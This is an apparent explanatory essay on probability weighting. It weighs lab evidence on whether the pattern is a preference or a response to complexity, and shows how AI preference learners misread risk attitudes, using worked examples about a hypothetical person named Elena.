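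The trade-off method still gives the correct utility curve here because it changes the payoff in only one event at a time. In the election experiment, it would measure how much a person values extra money if candidate 2 wins, even if money would be worth more or less to them under candidate 1. But it can't show how the value of a dollar under one candidate compares with its value under the other, and without that comparison we can't infer the person's beliefs from any set of bets. Asking the fan how likely her team is to win may work better than paying her for an accurate answer, because the value of the money would depend on the result.

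## Is probability weighting a stable preference or a response to complexity?

Laboratory subjects overweight small chances and underweight large ones even when they know the exact odds, so false beliefs about the odds cannot fully explain the pattern. It may reflect a stable preference about risk, or people may find gambles hard to evaluate and fall back on rough answers that produce the same pattern.

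### Weighting across people and countries

The best-known estimates come from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). They had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts, and fitted the answers with the function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The median γ for gains was 0.61. At that value, a 1% chance gets a weight of 5.5%, a 10% chance gets 19%, a 50% chance gets 42%, and a 90% chance gets 71%. The median for losses was 0.69, which distorts probabilities slightly less.

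The general shape also appears among students outside the United States. *All over the map* (L'Haridon and Vieider, 2019) reports the same experiment run with 2,939 students in 30 countries, for real money adjusted to local prices. In every country, subjects were less tolerant of risk when the chance of winning was higher. The overall level of risk-taking varied much more across countries. Subjects in poorer countries took more risks on average, so the point where overweighting turns into underweighting is not always near one third.

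Finding probability weighting in every country doesn't show that it is a preference, because a mistake that everyone makes would also appear in every country. Links between a person's measured weighting and her decisions elsewhere are more informative. *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2018) measured weighting in a representative US survey and asked the same people which stocks they owned. A single company's stock offers a small chance of a very large gain, so people who overweight small chances should put more into single stocks and less into diversified funds.

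Among people who owned stocks, those whose probability weighting was one standard deviation stronger held 12.7 percentage points more of their equity in individual companies, compared with an average share of 45%. They also tended to choose companies with positively skewed returns. That much extra weighting implied a loss of $2,504 a year for the average stockholder and $351 for the median one, relative to what they could have expected to earn at the same level of risk.

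Dimmock and colleagues conclude that probability weighting is a preference rather than a sign of poor numeracy. People with stronger weighting had slightly more education and better numerical reasoning, and the results were similar among college graduates. But a link between people's lottery choices and their portfolios would also arise if they used the same shortcut for both. Someone who treats every remote chance as "maybe one in ten" has a stable trait, even if she wouldn't defend treating chances that way.

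Answers also vary when the same person faces the same question twice. In *What Do We Really Know About Risk Preferences for Binary Lotteries?* (2026), Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger asked 800 people to value gambles and repeated five of the questions. After removing average differences between questions, they found a correlation of 0.57 between a person's two answers. People who gave a gamble an above-average value tended to do so again, but much of the variation was noise, even within one session.

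### How difficulty can produce the same curve

A person who doubts her own evaluation of a gamble may play safe by moving toward a middling answer. In a simple version, she acts on four-fifths of the true probability plus one-fifth of 50%:

a(p) = 0.8p + 0.2 × 50%

She then treats a 10% chance as 18%, a 50% chance as 50% and a 90% chance as 82%. All three are within five percentage points of the weights Prelec's function gives when γ is 0.65. She overweights the 10% chance because she responds too little to differences in probability, not because she has a special liking for small chances.

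Several economists have built models of this kind. For example, Khaw and co-authors explain lottery valuations by assuming that people care only about average payoffs but perceive numbers with some noise, and adapt their bids to that noise as well as they can.

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber tested the idea in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023). They asked subjects what a gamble was worth to them, then how certain they were that its true value to them lay within a narrow range around that figure. A subject who was 70% certain had a cognitive uncertainty of 30%. Subjects knew the odds, so this measured doubt about their own evaluation of the gamble. Subjects with more cognitive uncertainty gave valuations that responded less to probability, so their weighting curves were flatter. When Enke and Graeber made the gambles harder to evaluate, cognitive uncertainty rose and the curves flattened further.

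A larger project found a different relationship between confidence and choice. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, had subjects choose between a sure amount and a chance of $30 with nearly the same average payoff. In a second version, they divided every probability by five. People typically take more risk in the second version, as in Prelec's example of the one-in-a-million chance. Economists call this the common ratio effect.

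Subjects chose the safer option 19 percentage points less often in the version with smaller chances when they rated their confidence at 50 or more out of 100, but 15 points more often when they rated it below 50. This is the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty caused the effect, because the effect should then be strongest among people who doubt their choices.

Low confidence also meant different things to different subjects. Bernheim and colleagues asked another 600 people to explain it, and often the reason was that the gamble might turn out badly or that the two options seemed about equally good. Neither reason is a sign of a poor decision, so it is risky to treat a person's doubt as evidence that her choice was a mistake. These results don't contradict the link that Enke and Graeber found, because Bernheim and colleagues used a different question and different choices.

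### Lotteries with the risk removed

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, looked for probability weighting in tasks that involved no risk. Subjects saw a set of 100 boxes, for example 10 that each held $25 and 90 that held nothing. In the lottery version, a computer opened one box at random and paid out its contents. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, it opened all the boxes, added up the money and divided by 100, so this set always paid $2.50. Valuing that mirror at any other amount is a mistake, whatever a person's attitude to risk.

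In the main experiment, 184 online subjects priced the lottery and mirror versions of gambles to win or lose $25. They overvalued mirrors in which few boxes held money and undervalued those in which most did, as they did with lotteries. Averaged over these tasks, the distortion was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Extra weight on losses, another common finding about gambles, was about 80% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

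Subjects who showed more distortion in mirrors also tended to show more in lotteries (the correlation was 0.62), and three-quarters reported using identical or mostly similar strategies for the two. By Oprea's classification, 82% showed the typical pattern in mirrors, while 14% showed it only in lotteries. Oprea concludes that probability weighting is largely a mistake people make when something is hard to value, and that it reveals little about their taste for risk.

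### The dispute over the mirrors

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalyzed the data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (2025). They found that 75% of subjects made at least one error on questions testing their understanding of the payment rules. Among the other 25%, the median subject valued mirrors at exactly the amount the mirrors paid, but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

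Many answers were also incoherent. In a post on the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn reports that 21% of subjects valued a clearly worse gamble above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Some subjects probably thought the mirrors were lotteries. Others may have stopped paying attention, and careless answers alone can produce the same pattern as probability weighting.

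Suppose that four-fifths of subjects value a gamble at its average payoff and the rest pick a random amount between $0 and $25. The average valuation of a 10% chance of $25 is then $4.50, or 18% of the prize, and that of a 90% chance is $20.50, or 82%. The doubtful person above, who shrinks every probability toward the middle, gives the same valuations. But here no individual shrinks probabilities, and the median valuations equal the gambles' average payoffs.

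Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the result depends on using the median. Among subjects who made no errors, the average mirror valuation still differed from the true value in the usual direction in every task. About three-quarters of all wrong valuations erred in that direction, and subjects' distortions in mirrors and lotteries remained strongly correlated. Oprea adds that the questions were meant to teach the rules, and that error rates fell by more than half as subjects worked through them.

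But careless answers could produce all three results. For a 10% chance of $25, nine-tenths of the possible answers are too high, so random errors mostly go in the expected direction and raise the average. A subject who is careless with lotteries is also likely to be careless with mirrors. Oprea agrees that answers may drift toward the middle of the scale, but counts this as one of the shortcuts people use when valuation is difficult. Simonsohn calls the drift measurement error, and argues that a confusing experiment can't show how much such error there was in clearer ones.

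The reanalysis therefore undermines the claim that people treat lotteries and mirrors almost identically, because the participants who best understood the task did not. Those participants may still have made mistakes in valuing lotteries, since risk may itself make a gamble harder to think about. Oprea cites an experiment by Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa in which overbidding for an object was 20 percentage points less common when its value was certain.

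Simple choices between two options avoid part of the problem, since random answers push the results toward an even split. Two studies of such choices disagree. Ferdinand Vieider found that people made almost the same choices with lotteries as with mirrors. Wu found that people took more risk with unlikely gains than with likely ones in lotteries, but not in mirrors. However, only about half of Wu's subjects chose a 10% chance of a gain over receiving its average payoff for certain, which is weak evidence that people overweight small chances at all.

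Bernheim and colleagues ran the largest test. In their riskless tasks, subjects drew a ticket from a bag in which every ticket paid the same amount, written as a formula such as 0.5 × $30. At first the results resembled Oprea's. Subjects chose the safe option in 76% of the risky tasks and its counterpart in 64% of the riskless ones. Someone who cared only about average payoffs would have made these choices half the time. The common ratio effect was 17 percentage points in the risky tasks and 14 in the riskless ones.

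Bernheim and colleagues also had subjects fill in a table giving the chance and payment for each color of ticket. The patterns were much weaker in riskless tasks that subjects had described correctly, but remained strong in risky ones. In one part of the experiment, subjects chose the safe option in 75% of risky tasks they had described correctly and 67% of those they had described incorrectly. Misreading the odds or payoffs therefore doesn't explain their caution. These results concern caution and the common ratio effect, so they bear less directly on why people overpay for longshots.

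Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, objects to Oprea's conclusion on different grounds. Kahneman and Tversky based probability weighting on general principles of perception, which also apply where there is no risk, and never presented it as rational. Finding it in Oprea's riskless mirrors therefore supports their theory. Oprea uses "preference" only for what serves a person's welfare, but most economists use it for whatever a person's choices reveal, and in that sense probability weighting can be both a preference and a mistake.

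### Learning the odds by sampling

People often learn probabilities from experience instead of reading them, and they then choose quite differently. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave some students written odds. Other students could click two buttons as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before making one choice that counted.

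| Choice | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 32 points, or 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of 4 points, or 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |

Students who sampled acted as if they gave the rare outcome less weight than its probability warranted. They therefore avoided the gamble in the first choice, where the rare outcome was winning, and took it in the second, where the rare outcome was getting nothing.

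This need not mean that they had a different weighting function, because they may have misperceived the probabilities. The median student drew only about 15 samples, or seven or eight from each button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of winning has a 48% chance of never seeing a win, and could reasonably conclude that wins are rarer than they are. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues found that such sampling error was the largest cause of the gap between description and experience. But some of the gap remained when the samples matched the true odds, so how people learn a probability also seems to affect the weight they give it.

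### Does one weighting curve describe a person?

If probability weighting is a stable preference, the same curve should predict a person's choices when the prizes or the overall chances change. Bernheim and Sprenger tested whether it does when the prizes change in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2020), using gambles with three prizes. Suppose prize X has a 40% chance and prizes Y and Z have 30% each, with Y larger than Z. A person gets $5 more if Y comes up, and must state the largest cut to Z she would accept in return. Her answer measures the weight she puts on Y relative to Z.

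Someone who values every dollar equally and has rank-dependent weights with γ = 0.65 would give up $2.63 if X is the largest prize, because Y gets a weight of 21.1% and Z gets 40.0%. If X falls between Y and Z, the weight on Y rises to 32.4% and she would give up $4.04. If rank had no effect, she would give up $5 in both cases, because Y and Z are equally likely.

Bernheim and Sprenger found almost no change when the rank of X changed, although the standard estimates predict a change about ten times as large as any they saw. A nearly straight weighting curve would also produce this result, but they found clear distortion when they varied the probabilities. However, people avoided the absurd choices that follow from weighting each probability separately. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike complicated gambles, which would make a gamble with extra prizes less appealing.

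By contrast, *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* found that rank-dependent utility described most subjects better than expected utility, based on 100 lottery choices from each. This is a less direct test of rank dependence, because a model can fit choices well even if one of its assumptions is wrong. If Bernheim and Sprenger are right, neither probability weighting nor false belief depends on rank, so swapping which loss is larger would not reliably separate them.

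Farres and colleagues varied the overall chances and asked participants what prize would make a given chance of winning it as good as a smaller chance of $30. The table compares some of the average answers with the predictions for someone who values every dollar equally and weights probabilities by Prelec's function with γ = 0.65.

| Choice | Equal average payoff | Prelec's function | Average answer |
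|---|---|---|---|
| A sure prize, or a 10% chance of $30 | $3.00 | $5.40 | $6.33 |
| A sure prize, or a 90% chance of $30 | $27.00 | $23.80 | $20.77 |
| A 1% chance of a prize, or a 0.1% chance of $30 | $3.00 | $13.30 | $8.69 |
| A 1% chance of a prize, or a 0.9% chance of $30 | $27.00 | $28.80 | $20.46 |

The function is roughly right when one prize is certain. It fits poorly when both chances are small, since it implies that people barely distinguish a 0.9% chance from a 1% chance. A curved utility function wouldn't fix this, because with these weights the second row implies that $20.77 is worth 79% as much as $30, while the last row implies that $20.46, a smaller sum, is worth 96% as much.

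People seem to have compared the two chances with each other and responded too little to the ratio between them, whatever their absolute size. The complexity account would predict this if the ratio is the hard part to evaluate, but the pattern could also reflect an unusual kind of preference. Careless answers may have pulled some of the averages toward the middle, but Farres and colleagues found essentially the same overall patterns among the 705 subjects whose answers passed stricter checks. When a system learns preferences, a γ it estimates from choices with a sure option may not apply to choices between two longshots.

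### More time, help with the arithmetic or a different display

The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when the same person faces the same gamble under easier conditions.

| Change | If the weights are a stable preference | If they come from difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Less noise, but the same weights on average | Weaker distortion, if she uses the time to think |
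| Help with the arithmetic | No change | Weaker distortion, if the arithmetic was the hard part |
| A different display | No change, as long as the odds are clear | Stronger or weaker distortion, depending on the display |

The evidence on time and effort mildly supports the view that probability weighting is a response to complexity. In Oprea's data, people who decided quickly or did badly on reasoning puzzles showed stronger distortions. The distortions were weaker in a version with university students, more training and five times the stakes. But the quick deciders may have differed in other ways, and the student version changed several things at once. Oprea also cites a 2009 experiment by Gijs van de Kuilen in which probability weighting declined as subjects gained experience.

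Help with the arithmetic has made little difference to probability weighting. When Oprea replaced the 100 boxes with four, the distortions hardly changed, and earlier studies found that showing people a gamble's average payoff had little effect on how they valued it. We'd expect this if probability weighting were a preference. Oprea replies that the hard part of valuing a lottery is working out how one feels about the risk, which a calculator can't do. If that's right, both the preference account and the complexity account predict that arithmetic help will fail, so these results don't favor either one.

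Valuations depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In Oprea's main experiment, subjects chose between the gamble and various sure amounts from a list. In another version, they stated a value directly, under a payment rule that rewards honest answers. Switching between these methods changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. This is hard to explain if people have one settled set of weights and express it accurately, though it doesn't show which method better reflects what they want.

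Maria's assistant could make the same comparison for her. She would pay $2 for a 1% chance of $100. Suppose she knows the odds, and the assistant asks again a week later, shows her 100 boxes with one winner, or has her choose between the ticket and various sums of money. If she would pay about $2 every time, the extra weight she gives the 1% chance is at least her own and not a product of the display. If her price ranges from $1 to $4, the assistant has no single weight to learn, and its estimate of her taste for longshots will depend on how and when it asked.

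## What does a preference learner get wrong if it assumes the wrong model of choice?

Elena values every extra dollar equally and weights probabilities by Prelec's function with γ = 0.65. She knows that a ticket has a 1% chance of paying $1,000, but she treats the chance as 6.7%, so she would pay $67 for it. An AI assistant sees what she would pay and has to work out what she would want in other gambles.

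As with Maria's lottery ticket, an assistant that assumes expected utility and correct beliefs has to explain the $67 through utility alone. If it fits a power curve, u(x) = xᵃ, the exponent must satisfy

67ᵃ = 0.01 · 1,000ᵃ

which gives an exponent of about 1.71. The assistant concludes that Elena loves large prizes, and the same curve implies that she would pay $666 for a 50% chance of $1,000. In fact she gives the 50% chance a weight of 45.5% and would pay only $455.

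If someone offers a choice between that coin toss and a sure $600, the assistant will choose the toss. Elena would have taken the $600, which is worth $145 more to her than the toss. The toss also pays $100 less on average, so the assistant's choice is worse by both Elena's own weights and the true odds.

An assistant that attributes Elena's choice to a false belief makes different errors. It infers that she thinks the ticket has a 6.7% chance of winning, and predicts that she will pay only $10 once someone tells her the odds. But she already knows the odds and would still pay $67. The table compares the two assistants' predictions with what Elena would pay.

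| Gamble, with the odds stated | Elena | Assistant that infers a love of large prizes | Assistant that infers a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of $1,000 | $67 | $67 | $10 |
| 50% chance of $1,000 | $455 | $666 | $500 |
| 90% chance of $1,000 | $793 | $940 | $900 |
| 99% chance of $1,000 | $951 | $994 | $990 |

The last row is an insurance problem, because someone who owns $1,000 and has a 1% risk of losing it has a 99% chance of $1,000. Elena would pay $49 to remove the risk. The expected-utility assistant would pay at most $6, so it would turn down a policy costing $8 even though the average loss is $10.

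As with win bets at the racetrack, more data of the same kind would not help. Even if the assistant knew what Elena would pay for every chance of $1,000, it could match every price exactly with a utility curve on which $67 has 1% of the utility of $1,000, $455 has 50% and $793 has 90%. The error appears when the prize changes. On this curve, a 50% chance of $455 has a quarter of the utility of $1,000, so the assistant would predict that Elena would pay $290 for it, when she would actually pay $207.

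### Why behavior alone does not reveal what people want

The assistant could consider more explanations, but it would then need a way to choose among them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behavior cannot determine which explanation is correct. They describe a person by a reward function R, for what she wants, and a "planner" p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all her biases, false beliefs and limits of reasoning. In Elena's case, the value she places on money belongs to R and her probability weighting belongs to p.

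An observer sees only her policy π, meaning what she does in each situation. An explanation fits if

p(R) = π

Every possible reward function can be paired with some planner that produces Elena's policy π, since a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce π. Watching her for longer would not rule out any of these reward functions, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

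Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. Doubling all of Elena's utilities, for example, would not change which gamble is best for her. But here the candidates include reward functions that conflict completely, and an assistant cannot rule out a large shortfall by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible shortfall.

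### Why simplicity does not help

Preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, may not rule out a planner that ignores what a person wants, even though such a planner seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest.

| Explanation of Elena's behavior | What an assistant would do to serve her |
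|---|---|
| She wants nothing and follows π automatically | Anything, since no outcome matters to her |
| She wants only to do what π prescribes, and succeeds | Help her go on behaving exactly as she does |
| She wants only to avoid what π prescribes, and always fails | Stop her from doing what she does |

Any explanation has to reproduce π, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each explanation in the table adds only a few lines to that shortest program, so its length is close to the minimum.

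A realistic explanation must specify how strong each bias is and which parts of a person's behavior count as biased. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles. People gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

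This part of the case is a conjecture, because nobody has defined a realistic explanation precisely enough to measure its length. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design one in which the right explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations are easy to express.

Their result about reversed preferences does not depend on the conjecture. In the correct account of Elena, she likes money and chooses the gamble with the highest weighted value. If both parts are reversed, so that she dislikes money and always chooses what is worst for her, she makes the same choices and the program is hardly any longer. So even if the correct account were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count a program's running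 time, and find that the problem remains.

### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They do not conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

In Elena's case, modest assumptions eliminate most of the possibilities. Suppose the assistant takes it for granted that she prefers more money to less, and that she chooses the gamble with the highest w(p) · u(x). All the absurd explanations then disappear, along with the reversed one. However, the assistant may still be unable to separate w from u. If it raises both functions to the same power, the ranking of single-prize gambles does not change. Elena's choices among them therefore fit two descriptions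 equally well:

| | Utility of x dollars | Weight on 1% | Weight on 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena's actual preferences | x | 6.7% | 45.5% |
| An alternative that fits the same choices | x^1.71 | 1% | 26% |

A gamble with two prizes distinguishes them. Elena would pay $673 for a coin toss that pays either $1,000 or $400, while someone who fits the alternative description would pay $598. An assistant that assumes Prelec's one-parameter formula would never consider the alternative, because the formula doesn't allow the weights in that description. It would be right about Elena only because its assumption happened to be true.

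Another approach is to learn the link between wants and behavior from examples. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system on behavior whose correct rewards are known, then uses it to infer rewards from new behavior. This allows for many kinds of mistakes without describing each one in advance, but someone has to supply the correct rewards for the training examples. For people like Elena, that means first deciding how much of the $67 comes from a taste for large prizes, which is what the system was supposed to infer.

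It could also help to know how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice matches his bet instead of folding. She may want to win money and think, judging by the cards, that Bob is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has them. Alice wants opposite outcomes in the two cases, but she makes the same choice because her beliefs also differ.

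If we could see whether Alice estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, we could tell which account was right. We would still need to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a labeled computer program.

### How much harm can a slightly wrong model do?

Most learners use a simple choice model despite these problems. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares methods from economics with inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behavior. Both fields usually assume that people maximize expected reward given their beliefs.

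A learned reward can be useful for choices that resemble the training data even if it misdescribes what people want. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. The expected-utility assistant would likewise price Elena's original ticket perfectly.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard choice models can tolerate. A learner that assumes people always choose optimally cannot tolerate any error in that assumption. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model, which applies the Bradley-Terry rule to choices among many actions, can tolerate some. If it misjudges β, the person's reliability, it will still rank all courses of action correctly. Under many other errors it will still identify the best one, as long as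 the person is always most likely to take the action that is truly best.

Elena does not meet that condition. If her goal is money, a ticket that costs $50 and pays $10 on average is a bad buy, yet she is more likely to buy it than not. Her departures from expected utility are systematic, so a model that allows only for random mistakes does not protect the learner from misreading her preferences.

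Skalse and Abate also found that the learner needs to know exactly how much the person discounts the future and how likely she thinks each action is to produce each result. If she misperceives the odds, a learner that assumes she acts on the true ones fails the second requirement.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even small errors of this kind can cause large errors in the learned reward, contrary to what they expected in 2022. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank every course of action identically, to 1. However small the error in the assumed discount rate or probabilities, the learned reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one, a distance at which the two are nearly unrelated. Tiny changes in the observed behavior can produce even larger errors.

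The larger the stakes, the more a small error about the probabilities a person believes can distort the reward a learner infers. Suppose one bet risks $1 to win $99 and another risks $1,000 to win $99,000. At a 1% chance of winning, both have an average profit of zero. If a person believes the chance is 1.1%, she expects an average profit of 10 cents from the small bet and $100 from the large one. A learner that assumes she believes 1% calculates that the bets should be equally attractive, so it has to attribute her preference for the larger one to something she wants.

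These are worst-case results. The possible damage may be much smaller if the learner knows that the stakes are small or can otherwise rule out most reward functions. Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but note that the learner must not rule out the true reward. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which a wrong choice model caused large errors and a more accurate model reduced them.

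*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a positive result under a stricter assumption. The expert's behavior must match what the learner's model predicts for a reward slightly different from her true one. The learned reward then works about as well in new environments as the expert's own behavior would. Elena does not meet this assumption if her true reward is money. Under expected utility, her price for the 1% ticket implies an exponent of 1.71, while her price for the coin toss implies 0.88. No single power curve explains both, so the learner's error depends on which gamble it learned from.

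Preferences are also harder to infer from people who are still learning the odds. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies learners who eventually do almost as well as if they had always made the best fixed choices. In general, their behavior reveals which action they prefer in each situation, but not how much they prefer it or how they rank the rest. Assuming Boltzmann-style choice gives stronger guarantees, but the paper notes that this model does not capture the limits of human reasoning.

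### A robot that allows for probability weighting

Tung and colleagues tested what happens when a learner's choice model includes probability weighting. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. The robot could choose among seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They ran 50 simulations of each action in each scene and recorded five features: the robot's closest distance to a pedestrian, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress toward the goal, smoothness of the path and the number of collisions.

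Simulated users then compared pairs of actions. Some maximized expected utility, with fixed weights on the five features. Others followed cumulative prospect theory, which combines rank-dependent weighting with a value curve that treats gains and losses differently. In the milder version of this second type, losses counted 2.25 times as much as gains. In the stronger version, losses counted three times as much, and users also distorted probabilities more.

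Tung and colleagues trained an expected-utility learner and a prospect-theory learner on these comparisons. The prospect-theory learner jointly estimated the feature weights and the user's risk attitudes. Both learners then chose actions in new scenes and were scored on regret, the difference in value between the user's preferred action and the learner's choice.

Each learner had lower regret when its model matched the user. With expected-utility users, the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters made it learn less efficiently. With prospect-theory users, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as it saw more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's stayed higher. We would expect this pattern if the expected-utility learner was treating the users' attitudes to risk as part of what they valued.

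No human subjects took part, so the experiment shows only what would follow if people chose this way. It also can't show how much of the difference comes from probability weighting, because the prospect-theory users also differed from the others in how they valued larger outcomes and how much they disliked losses. These users knew the simulated probabilities exactly, so the experiment doesn't cover misperceived odds. A real person watching a robot might be wrong about how often it hits someone.

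The simulated probability weighting is stronger than the evidence supports. Tung and colleagues used Tversky and Kahneman's γ = 0.61 for gains in Prelec's formula, although Tversky and Kahneman had estimated it for a different one. This gives a 1% chance of a gain a weight of 7.9% instead of 5.5%. The simulations also leave out most rarer events. Each action has only 50 recorded results, so the rarest event has a probability of 2%. A collision with a 0.5% chance would usually not appear, although people may distort such small chances even more.

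The regret score depends on a judgment about what the user wants, because it measures each action by the user's own valuation, including any distortions. An assistant that buys Elena's ticket for $60 has made her $7 better off by her own valuation, but $50 worse off by the average payout. Tung and colleagues' comparison therefore shows which learner better reproduces the user's valuations, and it assumes that those distorted valuations are the right target.

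### Learning risk attitudes along with rewards

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method to infer a person's risk attitude from a sequence of decisions. They represent the risk attitude with a curve that transforms gains and losses relative to a reference point, and adjust the curve until the model's choices match the observed ones.

One experiment used simulated agents moving through a grid, where each step went in the intended direction 93% of the time. Agents with different risk attitudes took different routes past the squares that carried penalties. Using 10,000 recorded paths from one agent, the method recovered the agent's behavior closely when it assumed the right family of curves. With the wrong family, the average error in the predicted action probabilities was 0.054 instead of 0.015. The wrong curve still correctly predicted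 the agent's most likely route. A learner can therefore predict what someone will usually do while misrepresenting their attitude to risk.

Ratliff and Mazumdar make the problem easier by giving the learner the underlying rewards and the transition probabilities. In another test, simulated passengers chose between taking a ride and waiting for a lower price, in a model built from real Uber prices and travel times. The learner had to infer the passengers' attitudes to risk, but Ratliff and Mazumdar had already specified how satisfaction declined with waiting. For Elena, this would be like telling the assistant from the start that she values every dollar equally.

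Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues tried to infer a person's rewards and risk attitudes together. Ratliff and Mazumdar object that this approach does not distinguish the rewards from the way the person makes decisions.

*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) addresses this by letting the learner choose the questions. The learner starts with a list of candidate descriptions of the person, each combining a cost function with a rule for weighting outcomes by rank. It then looks for situations in which the candidates predict different choices. After each answer, it reduces its confidence in each candidate according to the cost that candidate assigns to the person's choice.

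Two questions would separate the three accounts of Elena considered at the start. The assistant could offer her $600 or a coin toss for $1,000. If she takes the $600, she does not have the strong love of large prizes that the expected-utility assistant inferred. The assistant could then tell her the odds of the 1% ticket and offer it for $40. If she believes the odds and still buys the ticket, a false belief about them cannot be the reason.

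Cheng and colleagues prove that the learner will eventually identify the true description even if it picks its questions at random. In simulations, the learner identified it much faster with well-chosen questions. The proof assumes that the true description is on the list of candidates, that people always choose optimally according to their own preferences, and that they accept the probabilities the learner sets. Cheng and colleagues also tested cases in which the true description was missing from the list, but left a fuller analysis to later work.

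Their list could not include Elena's true description, because their weighting rules can give extra weight only to worse outcomes. Such rules can describe cautious investors but not someone who overweights a small chance of winning. To explain the $67, the learner would have to attribute the difference to the cost function, and it would again infer that she loves large prizes.

A longer list would fix this, but questioning would still depend on assumptions. Suppose it also included a person who dislikes money and always picks what is worst for her. She would answer every question as Elena does, including the offer of $600. Cheng and colleagues exclude such a person by assuming that people choose what is best by their own standards, and no further question could test that assumption.

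## Do language models already weight probabilities as people do?

An assistant built on a language model may overweight small probabilities before it learns anything about Elena. It could have learned this by imitating people, since it trains on text in which people describe their gambles and on people's ratings of its answers. Or its developers could have used a training objective with the distortion built in. Tests of how models choose between lotteries are relevant to the first possibility, and two training methods derived from prospect theory are relevant to the second.

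### Copying what people do

Language models can copy reported human choices even when those choices reveal nothing about people's tastes. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one study, they told the models that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That choice is no evidence of a taste for Tenits, since 12 Tenits are worth more than 11 Tanas, but the models still favored the currency people had supposedly chosen.

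In another study, the prompts contained scientific papers on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The models showed more loss aversion when a paper reported more of it, even though the papers described it as a bias. These experiments put the human behavior in the prompt and did not test probability weighting. They make it plausible that models imitate people, but they do not show that training has given models a human weighting curve.

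### Curves fitted to lottery choices

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. They started with three pairs of gambles and varied the order of the options, whether the payoffs were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. Some versions stated the odds, while others showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Each model answered every version ten times.

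The table gives some of the fitted values. An exponent of 1 means straight-line utility, and a γ of 1 means no distortion.

| Chooser | Utility exponent, stated odds | γ, stated odds | Utility exponent, histories | γ, histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.57 | 0.82 |
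| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 1.53 | 0.74 |

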